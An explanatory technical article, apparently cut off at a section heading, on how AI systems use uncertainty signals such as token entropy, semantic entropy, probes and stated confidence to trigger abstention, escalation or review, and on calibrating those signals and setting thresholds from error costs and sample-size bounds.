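# Setting and testing the thresholds at which an AI system's uncertainty triggers an intervention

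## What is a threshold-based intervention, and which signals trigger it?

A threshold-based intervention is an action that an AI system takes when a measure of the model's uncertainty crosses a preset value. The system may withhold an answer, ask a person, look something up, undo a step or stop altogether. Engineers gave classifiers a "reject option" of this kind long before chatbots existed. The method is now also used with large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over a vocabulary. These models produce fluent answers that are false, and a user can rarely tell from the wording. The token probabilities carry some information about which answers are false, so a system can apply a threshold to them to decide when to intervene.

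Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey this change of use in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*. They distinguish a passive metric, which is a score used to diagnose a finished output, from an active signal, which feeds back into the system and triggers an action while it is still working. They argue that passive metrics are not enough for systems that reason over many steps or use tools, because an early mistake can derail everything after it and a score at the end comes too late to prevent that. The survey has no large comparative experiments of its own, so it is more useful as an overview of methods than as evidence that they work.

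### One question from start to finish

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a language model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even when only the random seed changes.

The model writes its answer, and the system then draws ten more answers to the same question. Suppose six name G12C and four name G12D. The system computes a signal of 0.67 (the formula comes below). This exceeds the designers' threshold of 0.5, so the system withholds the answer and shows the pharmacist a message that the assistant has no reliable answer, with a link to the drug's label. If nine of the ten had agreed, the signal would have been 0.33 and the system would have shown the answer.

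Even this small case can go wrong in two ways. If the original answer was G12C, the system has withheld a correct answer. If all ten samples give G12D, the signal is zero and a wrong answer passes. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found small models repeating the same wrong answer in this way.

### Signals from probabilities and activations

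An uncertainty signal is a number, computed from the model's output probabilities or internal activations, that should be higher when the model is likely to be wrong. The signals that need the least extra compute use only values the model has already produced while writing its answer.

The mean negative log-likelihood takes the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote and averages the negative logarithms. For a question x and an answer of n tokens y₁ … yₙ:

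NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95 have an average negative log-probability of 0.28. Without dividing by the number of tokens, n, longer answers would tend to look less certain, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. Farquhar and colleagues remark that this length correction has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

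The choice of which tokens to average affects how useful the score is. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) studied five small open models on maths word problems, where the model writes out its reasoning and then a final number. The tokens of the final number had probabilities close to one whether the number was right or wrong. This makes sense because the number more or less follows from the reasoning already written, even when that reasoning is wrong. Averaging over the whole text gave a more useful score, because small differences between right and wrong solutions add up.

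Token entropy concerns a single position and all the tokens that the model could have written there:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely, p₁ − p₂. A small margin means high uncertainty, so a system either triggers an intervention when the margin falls below the threshold or uses 1 − (p₁ − p₂) as its signal.

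Entropy and margin can rank positions differently by uncertainty. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If one token has probability 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each, the margin is 0.39 and the entropy is 3.13. The second position is therefore more uncertain than the first by entropy but less uncertain by margin. UnCert-CoT, a code-generation method in Zhang and colleagues' survey, computes one of the two measures at critical points, such as the first token of a new line after the indentation. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the model reasons step by step there. Otherwise it writes the code directly.

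All of these numbers mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are three different strings, and a model that divides its probability among them looks uncertain although the answer never changes. Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is semantic entropy. The system samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, with a second language model judging the entailment. It then takes the entropy over groups:

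SE = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the groups of meaning c

P(c | x) is the combined probability of the answers in group c. If a provider hides the probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group can be used instead. The sotorasib example uses these shares, which gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performs about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

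The grouping can also be wrong. Asked in what year or on what date the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The algorithm put these in separate groups, so a correct answer got a high entropy. The other drawback is that sampling five to ten answers takes about five to ten times as much compute as generating one.

A trained probe can predict whether semantic entropy is high or low without sampling several answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regressions to make this prediction from hidden states, the vectors of activations inside the model at a given layer and token. To get the training labels, they sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. Once trained, the probe needs only one hidden state and adds almost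 no computation. It can even run on the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

A correctness probe is built the same way but learns to predict whether the answer was right, so its training labels require an answer key. The entropy probe's labels come from disagreement among the model's own samples instead. Kossen and colleagues found that their entropy probes generalized to new tasks better than correctness probes, though they did not perform as well as full sampling.

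### Confidence stated in words

Some systems prompt the model for an answer and a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 100, and use the score as the signal. This works through any text interface, including those that expose no probabilities. But the model generates the score as text, so the score isn't a measurement of the distribution that the answer came from.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested stated confidence in eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but the median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on every task. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly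 changed with model size.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, likewise reports that stated confidence tends to be too high. But another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), cites a study in which models trained on human preferences stated confidences that were more reliable than their output probabilities. *Know Your Limits* also cites findings that such training can leave the output probabilities poorly calibrated, so stated confidences could be more reliable than those probabilities and still be unreliable.

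The p(True) method combines questioning the model with reading its token probabilities. The system asks the model whether its answer is true, ignores the word it returns, and calculates P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) from the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False". One minus that value is an uncertainty signal in the strict sense. The method needs another pass through the model, but Ma and colleagues found that adding the query to the end of the original text, instead of starting a new prompt, cut the extra token processing by 88% with about the same calibration.

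### What the actions cost

Abstaining costs almost nothing to run, but the user goes without an answer that may have been right. Escalating to a person takes that person's time and makes the user wait. Escalating to a larger model requires a second, more expensive call, and the larger model may be wrong too.

Kossen and colleagues point out that retrieving documents adds expense and delay, which is the reason to do it selectively. A method called UALA has the model draft an answer first and calls a tool only if the draft's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues rate it as needing little computation and engineering effort, though they describe all such ratings as subjective. They also note that it doesn't account for tools returning false information. If the output is code, the system can run tests instead. Tests take computing time, somebody has to write them, and passing them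 rules out only the errors they cover.

Undoing a step means going back to an earlier point in the reasoning where uncertainty was low and continuing from there. Zhang and colleagues rate the computation required as medium and the engineering effort as high, and warn that a model can get stuck in a loop of corrections. An agent may also be unable to undo some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding up the uncertainty over the steps so far and comparing the total with a threshold before any irreversible or expensive action.

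Stopping early saves computation and can follow either of two opposite rules. The first ends the reasoning when uncertainty is already low, at the risk of a premature answer. ThoughtTerminator, for example, estimates whether the model has enough to answer and, if so, cuts off further thinking. The second rule abandons a run when uncertainty has risen too far, which also discards runs that would have reached a correct answer.

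### One hundred outputs

This example uses invented numbers to define the basic metrics. A model produces 100 outputs, 80 correct and 20 wrong, so the base error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong without intervention, is 20%. The signal runs from 0 to 1, and the system intervenes on every output whose signal is above the threshold. The last three columns show the results when the threshold is set at the upper end of each row's band.

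| Signal | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Coverage | Accepted-error rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 40 | 2 | 42% | 4.8% | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 24 | 4 | 70% | 8.6% | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12 | 6 | 88% | 13.6% | 5% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 4 | 8 | 100% | 20% | 0% |

With a threshold of 0.4, 70 of the 100 outputs pass without intervention, so coverage, the share of outputs that pass, is 70%. Six of those 70 are wrong, so the accepted-error rate, called selective risk in the research literature, is 6/70, or 8.6%. The system also intervenes on 16 of the 80 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of 20%.

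The false alarm rate is the share of all correct outputs that are escalated. A reviewer who receives the 30 escalated cases sees a different proportion, because 16 of them, more than half, were correct. With agents, the count may also run over steps or whole runs instead of outputs, and the rates will differ. The "over-conservativeness score" that Wen and colleagues list differs from the false alarm rate because it counts abstentions among all questions the system ought to answer, whether or not the model's answer would have been correct.

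AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen correct one. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If a tie within a band counts as half, the wrong output has the higher signal in 1,292 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random signals would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. All four rows have the same AUROC, although their accepted-error rates range from 4.8% to 20%.

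Farquhar and colleagues tested open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are now old. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy scored 0.790, p(True) 0.698, ordinary entropy over token sequences 0.691 and a correctness probe 0.687. In Shen's study of small models, stated confidence scored between 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.66. The two studies used different questions and models, so their figures are not directly comparable.

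### Calibrating the score and setting the threshold

People often say "calibration" for two separate jobs. Score calibration transforms a signal so that its value reads as a probability. Threshold setting picks the value at which the system acts. Both use a calibration set: labelled examples from the application, kept apart from the training and test data. (An application is one model doing one kind of task for one kind of user, with its own costs of error and interruption.)

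Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the first job with an example: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of how far a score falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions n(b):

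ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, summed over the bins b

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of those are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.75, and 22 are right, so the gap is 0.20. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

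Three methods of correction are standard. In the form that Shen uses, with c for the raw confidence, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) and σ for the inverse of the logit:

- Temperature scaling replaces c with σ(logit(c) / T), where T is a single number fitted on the calibration set. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75.
- Platt scaling replaces c with σ(a · logit(c) + b). The added constant b can shift every score up or down.
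- Isotonic regression fits whatever staircase matches the data best, provided that it never goes down.

Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on image and document classifiers, but no value of T can move a score across 0.5. This matters for stated confidence because temperature scaling cannot correct a model that always claims more than 50% and is right less than half the time. Eight of Shen's 22 model-task pairs ran into that limit. For the smallest Gemma 3 model on the science questions, ECE was 0.687 raw, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar drop for Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.568 raw to 0.302 with temperature scaling and 0.008 with Platt scaling.

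The case for isotonic regression is less settled. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) rules it out on the grounds that it tends to overfit datasets of the size usual in software engineering. Ma and colleagues found it often effective with as few as 50 examples. It beat temperature scaling in all 15 of their model-dataset pairs when applied to the average of the answer tokens' probabilities, and in 14 when applied to the geometric mean. But on p(True), where they compared it with full Platt scaling, Platt had the lower error in eight pairs, isotonic regression had the lower error in six, and the two tied in one.

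None of this helps a system tell right answers from wrong ones. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), which applies the maps to a 70-billion-parameter model, notes that they leave the answers unchanged. A map that strictly preserves order, as temperature scaling always does and Platt scaling does whenever a is positive, also leaves the ranking unchanged. Shen proves that AUROC therefore stays the same, as does every available combination of coverage and accepted-error rate. If a map turns 0.9 into 0.75, a threshold of 0.9 on the raw score lets through the same answers as a threshold of 0.75 on the rescaled score. Isotonic regression can make things slightly worse, because it can give the same value to answers that had different scores. In Shen's data, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3,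 which leaves fewer places to put a threshold.

So a score can be well calibrated and almost useless for this purpose. If every answer gets a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is only 0.5. The smallest Qwen model in Shen's paper comes close to this on the science questions, with an accuracy of 33.7%, an ECE of 0.022 after Platt scaling and an AUROC of 0.522.

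Setting a threshold doesn't require probabilities. Phillips and colleagues set a target for the accepted-error rate, then choose the largest threshold at which the observed rate on the calibration set doesn't exceed that target. With a target of 10%, the table above gives a threshold of 0.4, and this works without knowing what a signal of 0.4 means. Weighing the chance of an error against its consequences does require a calibrated score.

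Three questions then remain about any such system: whether the signal ranks errors above correct outputs in the application at hand, whether the chosen threshold keeps its target error rate on outputs outside the calibration set, and whether the intervention improves performance on the task. Signal-level metrics such as AUROC measure the ranking. Measuring the improvement requires a task-level metric, which counts the tasks completed, harm avoided and money spent by the whole system with the intervention switched on. Zhang and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly test whether a score identifies errors, and generally leave out what happens once a system acts on it.

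## How do an application's costs determine the threshold?

Once a score reads as a probability of error, the threshold follows from what an intervention gains and what it costs. Let q be the calibrated probability that an output is wrong. Intervening on a wrong output gains B compared with letting it pass, and intervening on a correct output loses C. The expected gain is qB − (1 − q)C, which is positive when

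q > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

In the simplest case, every review costs h, whether or not the output was wrong, and every uncaught error costs L. Then B = L − h and C = h, and the rule becomes

q > h / L

If an output has probability q of being wrong and an error costs L, letting it pass costs qL on average. Reviewing it costs h, so the system should request review when q exceeds h/L. This assumes that reviewers catch and correct every error. If they catch and correct only 80%, the threshold rises to h / (0.8L). If the intervention can also spoil correct results, the formula must include the rates at which it fixes failing tasks and spoils successful ones.

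Suppose a review costs £5. In one application an uncaught error costs £20, so the threshold is 5/20 = 0.25. In another it costs £500, so the threshold is 5/500 = 0.01. If the same model gives an output a 10% chance of being wrong in both applications, the expected loss in the first is £2, which is less than the cost of a review, so the output should pass. In the second the expected loss is £50, so somebody should review it.

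The 100 invented outputs, 20 of which were wrong, illustrate how this affects the total cost. The error rate rose from 5% in the lowest band of the signal to 14%, 33% and then 67% in the highest.

| Outputs reviewed | Reviews | Uncaught errors | Total cost if an error costs £20 | Total cost if an error costs £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0 | £500 | £500 |
| Signal above 0.2 | 58 | 2 | £330 | £1,290 |
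| Signal above 0.4 | 30 | 6 | £270 | £3,150 |
| Signal above 0.6 | 12 | 12 | £300 | £6,060 |
| None | 0 | 20 | £400 | £10,000 |

At £20 per error, the break-even error probability is 0.25, which lies between the 14% and 33% bands. This puts the threshold at a signal of 0.4, and that row has the lowest cost. At £500 per error, the break-even probability is 1%. Even the safest band has an error rate above that, so the cheapest policy is to review everything and the signal saves nothing. The signal would save money only if it could pick out a group with an error rate below 1%.

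The threshold on q applies to each output separately, so it differs from the accepted-error rate, which is the share of passing outputs that are wrong. Most outputs that pass are well below the threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 0.25, 8.6% of the outputs that pass are wrong, not 25%.

Errors within one application can also differ in how much harm they do. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) study agents that call software tools. They contrast a call that looks up the wrong tennis player with one that wipes the user's file system when the user asked to remove a single file. If a system can estimate the loss L for each action, it can compare qL with h each time, which gives deletions a much lower threshold than lookups. Subramani and colleagues use one average loss for each kind of outcome and acknowledge that this makes the decisions cruder.

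### What a threshold of 0.5 assumes

Intervening whenever an output is more likely wrong than right is the best policy only if B equals C. In the review example, that happens only when an uncaught error costs exactly twice as much as a review.

ExpSeek, a method for agents that search the web, gets its threshold from this halfway point. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpSeek*, use the average token entropy of a step as the signal. When it is high, a second model reads the history, consults a store of past mistakes and writes some guidance for the agent. To find the threshold, they had a model compare failed runs with successful ones and mark each step of the failed runs as right or wrong. They then fitted a logistic regression of step correctness on entropy H:

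P(wrong | H) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wH + b))

The threshold is H = −b/w, where the fitted probability is 0.5. Repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the steps and keeping the middle 95% of the resulting thresholds gives a range. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the range was 0.314 to 0.413 for intermediate steps and 0.225 to 0.257 for final answers. The agent gets no guidance below the range and always gets it above the range, except straight after a previous intervention. Within the range, the chance of guidance rises linearly from 0 to 1. The width of the range reflects how uncertain the fit is, and the calculation doesn't include the cost of guidance.

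The results can be used to weigh accuracy against running time. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, Qwen3-8B answered 29.1% correctly without guidance and took 67 seconds per question. With the entropy threshold, it answered 36.9% correctly in 128 seconds. With guidance as often as the method allows, regardless of entropy, it answered 38.8% correctly in 330 seconds. Each additional correct answer therefore takes about 13 minutes of running time when moving from no guidance to the threshold, and nearly three hours when moving from the threshold to the most frequent guidance. Which policy is best depends on how much a correct answer is worth, which can't be determined from a fitted probability of 0.5.

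The difference between 36.9% and 38.8% may be noise, since constant guidance scored slightly lower than threshold-triggered guidance on another benchmark, xbench. It also took twice as long there. When Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold and the minimum gap between interventions on GAIA, they found settings that were more accurate than the halfway point. Accuracy reached 43.0% at about two interventions per question and hardly improved beyond six. They tried 21 settings on the same test questions, so part of that gain could be luck.

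### Measures of a signal that include costs

AUROC and calibration error don't reflect how serious errors are in a given application. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues therefore propose expected tool-calling utility. The agent earns 1 credit for running a correct call, loses a chosen amount for running a wrong one, and gets 0 for not running a call. If the loss is 9 credits, the agent should run a call only when its confidence is above 0.9, so it holds back when q is 0.1 or more. A loss of 1 credit gives a confidence threshold of 0.5, and a loss of one ninth of a credit gives 0.1. Expected tool-calling utility is the average number of credits per call when the agent follows this rule.

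They used it to test MICE, which estimates confidence by decoding text from the model's intermediate layers and comparing it with the final output. The test used 750 requests and three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the penalty for errors was low, all the estimators did about equally well, because running every call was already close to the best policy. MICE did clearly better than the others when the penalty was medium or high.

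Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, reduce the costs to one parameter, u = B / (B + C), the relative value of abstaining from a wrong answer. Their rule is to trust an output when its confidence is above u, which is the cost rule again with confidence in place of q. At £5 per review, u is 0.75 if an error costs £20 and 0.99 if it costs £500. The measure, called Euro, divides the utility that an estimator achieves by the utility of an oracle that is never mistaken about which outputs are right:

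Euro = [(1 − u) · (correct outputs trusted) + u · (wrong outputs withheld)] / [(1 − u) · (all correct outputs) + u · (all wrong outputs)]

They argue that calibration alone is insufficient, using the example of a model that is right half the time. One estimator gives every output a confidence of 0.5, the perfectly calibrated but uninformative score described earlier. Another gives 0.75 to every correct output and 0.25 to every wrong one. Its calibration error is 0.25, yet a threshold of 0.5 separates its correct outputs from its wrong ones without error. At u = 0.5, Euro is 0.5 for the first estimator and 1 for the second.

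At u = 0.9, neither estimator's output ever exceeds the threshold, so both withhold everything and score 0.9. A system that lets nothing through can have a high Euro at high error costs, so coverage should be reported alongside Euro. Calibration also still matters, because rescaling the second estimator's 0.75 to nearly 1 would make it perfect at u = 0.9 as well, but no rescaling would do the same for the first.

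The experiments, on six open models of up to 14 billion parameters, fit the argument. On tool calls, rescaling the model's raw probability gave a calibration error of 0.02 and an average Euro of 0.78. A classifier trained on activations from the later layers had a higher calibration error, 0.07, and a higher Euro, 0.87, although the difference in calibration error was not statistically significant. On multiple-choice questions, the two methods scored almost the same in the lowest third of values of u, at 0.90 and 0.91, but 0.74 and 0.80 in the highest third. On summaries of scientific papers, every method, including the uncorrected raw probability, scored 0.92 in the highest third, which suggests that they all withheld nearly everything.

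Averages over the whole range of u are useful for comparing estimators in general, but a team with one application should look at the value of u that matches its own costs.

### Escalating to a larger model

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) minimises the cost of using two models to turn photo-search queries into fields such as camera, lens and aperture. A model with 4 billion parameters answers first. Its uncertainty signal is one minus its average token margin, and isotonic regression fitted on 22,500 labelled queries converts this signal into an error probability. If that probability is above the threshold, a model with 12 billion parameters answers instead. Kotte used another 15,000 queries to choose the lowest-cost threshold that met an accuracy target, then tested it on 37,500 more.

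The small model alone had a normalised cost of 1.00 and scored 0.847 on micro-F1, which penalises both missed and invented fields. The large model alone cost 3.02 and scored 0.932. UCCI reached the target of 0.91 at a cost of 2.08, 31% less than the large model. An entropy threshold reached the same target at 2.31, and a conformal method, which picks its threshold to control an error rate, reached it at 2.18.

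The 31% saving omits the small model's cost on escalated queries. Kotte counts only the large model's cost for these, but the small model has to answer every query first because its margins are used to decide which ones to escalate. An average cost of 2.08 implies that the system escalated 53% of queries. If each of those costs 4.02 for both models, the average rises to about 2.61 and the saving falls to about 13%. The other routing methods also need the small model's answer, so including its cost doesn't change how the methods rank.

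The comparison with the conformal method doesn't support Kotte's conclusion that the calibration is the part worth engineering. The conformal method used the same token margin without calibration, and isotonic regression preserves the ranking apart from ties. Two thresholds on the same ranking that reach the same accuracy should escalate nearly the same queries at nearly the same cost. The paper also reports that UCCI exceeds the accuracy target by 0.01 at a cost of 2.00, which is hard to reconcile with its reported minimum cost of 2.08 for meeting that target. This is a single-author preprint about one private workload, so its design is more useful to other teams than its percentages.

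### Escalating to a person

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) study content moderation, where a language model judges whether a post breaks a policy and the system either accepts the verdict or sends it to a human reviewer. They trained a ridge regression to predict whether the verdict is correct. Its inputs include token probabilities, entropy, stated confidence and whether the model reported that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. They then tried confidence thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest cost.

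They calculated the cost of a review (h) from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error (L) from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under the rule q > h/L, a review is therefore worth its cost only if the chance that the verdict is wrong (q) is more than about 64%.

For gpt-4o-mini on a set of English texts, they report a cost of $38, against $132 for the best single-signal baseline and $127 for accepting every verdict. But their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It correctly leaves the error's cost out of the total, but then subtracts that cost as well. The reported figures imply that the system caught about 100 of the 150 errors with 148 reviews. Adding the costs of the reviews and the uncaught errors gives roughly $120 for their method and $219 for the baseline. Their method is still much better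 than the baseline, which needed 331 reviews to catch about as many errors, but it saves only a few dollars compared with accepting every verdict.

On a set of videos, the reported cost for the same model is $22, against $42 for accepting every verdict. The figures imply that 80 reviews caught about 36 of 45 errors, so 45% of the reviewed verdicts were wrong, well short of the 64% needed to break even. Without double counting, the total is about $56, which is more than the $42 cost of reviewing nothing. The double counting makes these reviews look worthwhile because it halves the apparent break-even point to 32%.

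The estimated cost of an error matters just as much. Counting only lost custom leaves out the harm to people who see a violent video that the system let through. If an error cost ten times as much, the break-even point would be 6.4% and the 80 reviews would clearly be worth their cost.

### When nobody agrees what an error costs

A team that can't agree on L can instead, for example, fix the number of outputs people will review and send them those with the highest signals. This needs only a ranking, not a calibrated probability. It doesn't settle whether the remaining errors are tolerable, whether the last few reviews were worth paying for, or how to divide reviews among different kinds of input. The threshold also changes with the workload. If reviewers can check 30 outputs and 200 arrive instead of 100, coverage (the share of outputs that skip review) rises from 70% to 85%, even though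 the outputs are no safer.

The other option is an error budget, a maximum for the accepted-error rate or a minimum for accuracy, as in UCCI. This doesn't fix the amount of reviewing. Kotte recalculated the results as if the large model cost five or ten times as much as the small one, and the threshold didn't change, because the accuracy target had already determined it. An error budget also treats all errors alike, so a misspelt name counts as much as a wrong dose. Some budgets may be impossible to meet without reviewing everything. In the table of 100 outputs, a limit of 1% would require this, because even the safest band has an error rate of 4.8%.

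A team can work out the cost of an error that either budget implies. With 30 reviews at £5 each, the threshold in the table is at a signal of 0.4. The last group to be reviewed has an error rate of one in three, so catching an error there costs £15. The next group down has an error rate of one in seven, so catching an error there would cost £35. A budget of 30 reviews is therefore right if an uncaught error costs between £15 and £35. An error budget of 10% leads to the same threshold and the same range. Tightening it to 5% would require 28 more reviews to catch four more errors, which is worthwhile only if an uncaught error costs more than £35.

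If one person puts the cost of an error at £18 and another at £30, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because both figures give the same threshold. Someone who puts it at £500 should object to the budget itself.

### Suggested thresholds by type of use

Some papers offer default thresholds. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe that reads a model's hidden states, marks the separate claims in a response and gives each a score from 0 to 1. They suggest flagging claims that score above about 0.3 in high-stakes settings such as medical or legal review, 0.5 in customer assistants and 0.7 in low-stakes uses such as help with creative writing. The thresholds are sensibly lower where errors cost more, but they give no cost calculation. If the score were a probability of error, the rule q > h/L would make 0.3 the right threshold when a missed error costs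 about 3.3 times as much as a check. If checking a medical claim takes £5 of a professional's time, a threshold of 0.3 implies that a missed error costs about £17. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to ratios of 2 and about 1.4, so the suggested thresholds imply that a missed error in medical review is only a little more than twice as costly, relative to a check, as one in creative writing.

The probe is trained to predict how often 20 other samples from the same model contradict a claim. Its score is therefore not quite the probability that the claim is false, because a model can repeat the same falsehood in every sample. Independent annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside sources, and 5.8% of the 1,562 claims with a contradiction rate below 0.2 were false. A threshold of 0.3 would leave nearly all of these 1,562 claims unchecked, but checking them is worthwhile if a missed error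 costs more than about 17 times as much as a check, as it plausibly could in medicine or law.

Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from an error budget on representative data, much as Phillips and colleagues do. They say that a 10% budget, for example, corresponds to about 80% coverage. In their own results, the error rate is 10.5% at 80% coverage and 7.9% at 60%, so a strict 10% limit would require flagging slightly more than a fifth of the claims.

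## How many labelled examples does it take to trust a threshold?

Phillips and colleagues' rule is to use the loosest threshold that keeps the observed accepted-error rate within the error budget. With a budget of 10%, the rule gave a threshold of 0.4 for the 100 invented outputs. Seventy outputs passed, including 6 errors.

The observed rate depends partly on chance, though. If the true accepted-error rate at some threshold is 12%, there is still about a one-in-three chance that 100 accepted calibration examples will contain 10 or fewer errors, making the threshold appear to meet a 10% budget. The rule also compares many thresholds and keeps the loosest that appears to pass, so any threshold that is slightly too loose could be chosen because it passed by chance. The error rate observed at the chosen threshold therefore tends to be lower than the rate users will see.

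A team that only wants a better average score can choose a threshold with few labelled examples. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, multiple-choice questions worth 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 or −2 for a wrong answer. They chose each model's threshold using just 20 labelled questions, and every model's average score matched or beat its score without abstention. Using half of the questions worked only slightly better, while using 10 worked much worse. With a 2-point penalty, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 60.0 to 65.2 per 100 questions. Falcon 7B's rose from −112.9 to −2.7, close to the zero it would get by never answering. This method does not limit the error rate, and 20 questions are too few to establish even a 10% limit.

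### An upper bound on the error rate

To support a claim about a limit, a team needs the highest true error rate that is still plausible given its data. The Clopper–Pearson bound provides this. Suppose n calibration outputs pass the threshold and k of them are wrong. If the true accepted-error rate is R, then k follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound U is the largest R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

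U = BetaInv(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k)

BetaInv(p; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability p. Any statistics package can compute it. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which uses this bound to choose thresholds, sets δ = 0.05, so the bound is at or above the true rate for at least 95% of the calibration sets a team could have drawn.

At a threshold of 0.4, 6 of the 70 accepted outputs were errors, an observed rate of 8.6% with an upper bound of 16.2%. At the stricter threshold of 0.2, 2 of 42 were errors, which gives an upper bound of 14.2%. Both bounds exceed 10%, so neither threshold has been shown to meet a 10% limit. With 250 labelled outputs in the same proportions, the stricter threshold would have 5 errors among 105, and its upper bound would be just below 10%. The 0.4 threshold would need about 1,750 labelled outputs because its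 observed error rate is much closer to the limit.

The calculation assumes that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a new group of users or a new version of the model. It also assumes that the examples are independent. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) states its assumption as exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information, but its proof uses the stronger condition of independence. Two hundred questions about ten documents can break that condition. A model that misreads one document may get twenty answers wrong together, which would make the bound too low.

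### The smallest samples that can pass

If none of the accepted examples is wrong, the arithmetic is short. With a true error rate equal to the limit α, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − α)ⁿ. The sample supports the limit when this chance is at most δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The table shows how many accepted examples are needed at 95% confidence. The last column includes a correction, explained below, for a team that tries 20 thresholds.

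| Limit | No errors | One error | Two errors | No errors, 20 thresholds tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 57 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 597 |

These are counts of accepted examples. If 70% of outputs pass, a team needs to draw about 85 to get 59 accepted examples. Once it has fixed the threshold, it only has to label the accepted outputs, because the rest don't enter the calculation.

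These figures are minimums, and a team that labels only 29 accepted outputs will often fail to confirm a good threshold. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance that all 29 are correct is 56%. If it is 5%, half the limit, the chance is 23%. With a true rate of 5%, a team would need about 180 accepted examples to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is below the 10% limit.

The 95% is also easy to misread as the chance that a threshold which passed is safe. The guarantee is that the procedure will set an unsafe threshold at most 5% of the time, and setting no threshold counts as a success. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example with a 20% limit on the error rate, a true error rate of 40% and a signal unrelated to the errors. With a sample of 20, a threshold passes only if all 20 outputs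 are correct, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate. This happens about once in 27,000 samples, so the procedure easily meets the guarantee, but whenever it does set a threshold, 40% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

### The price of trying several thresholds

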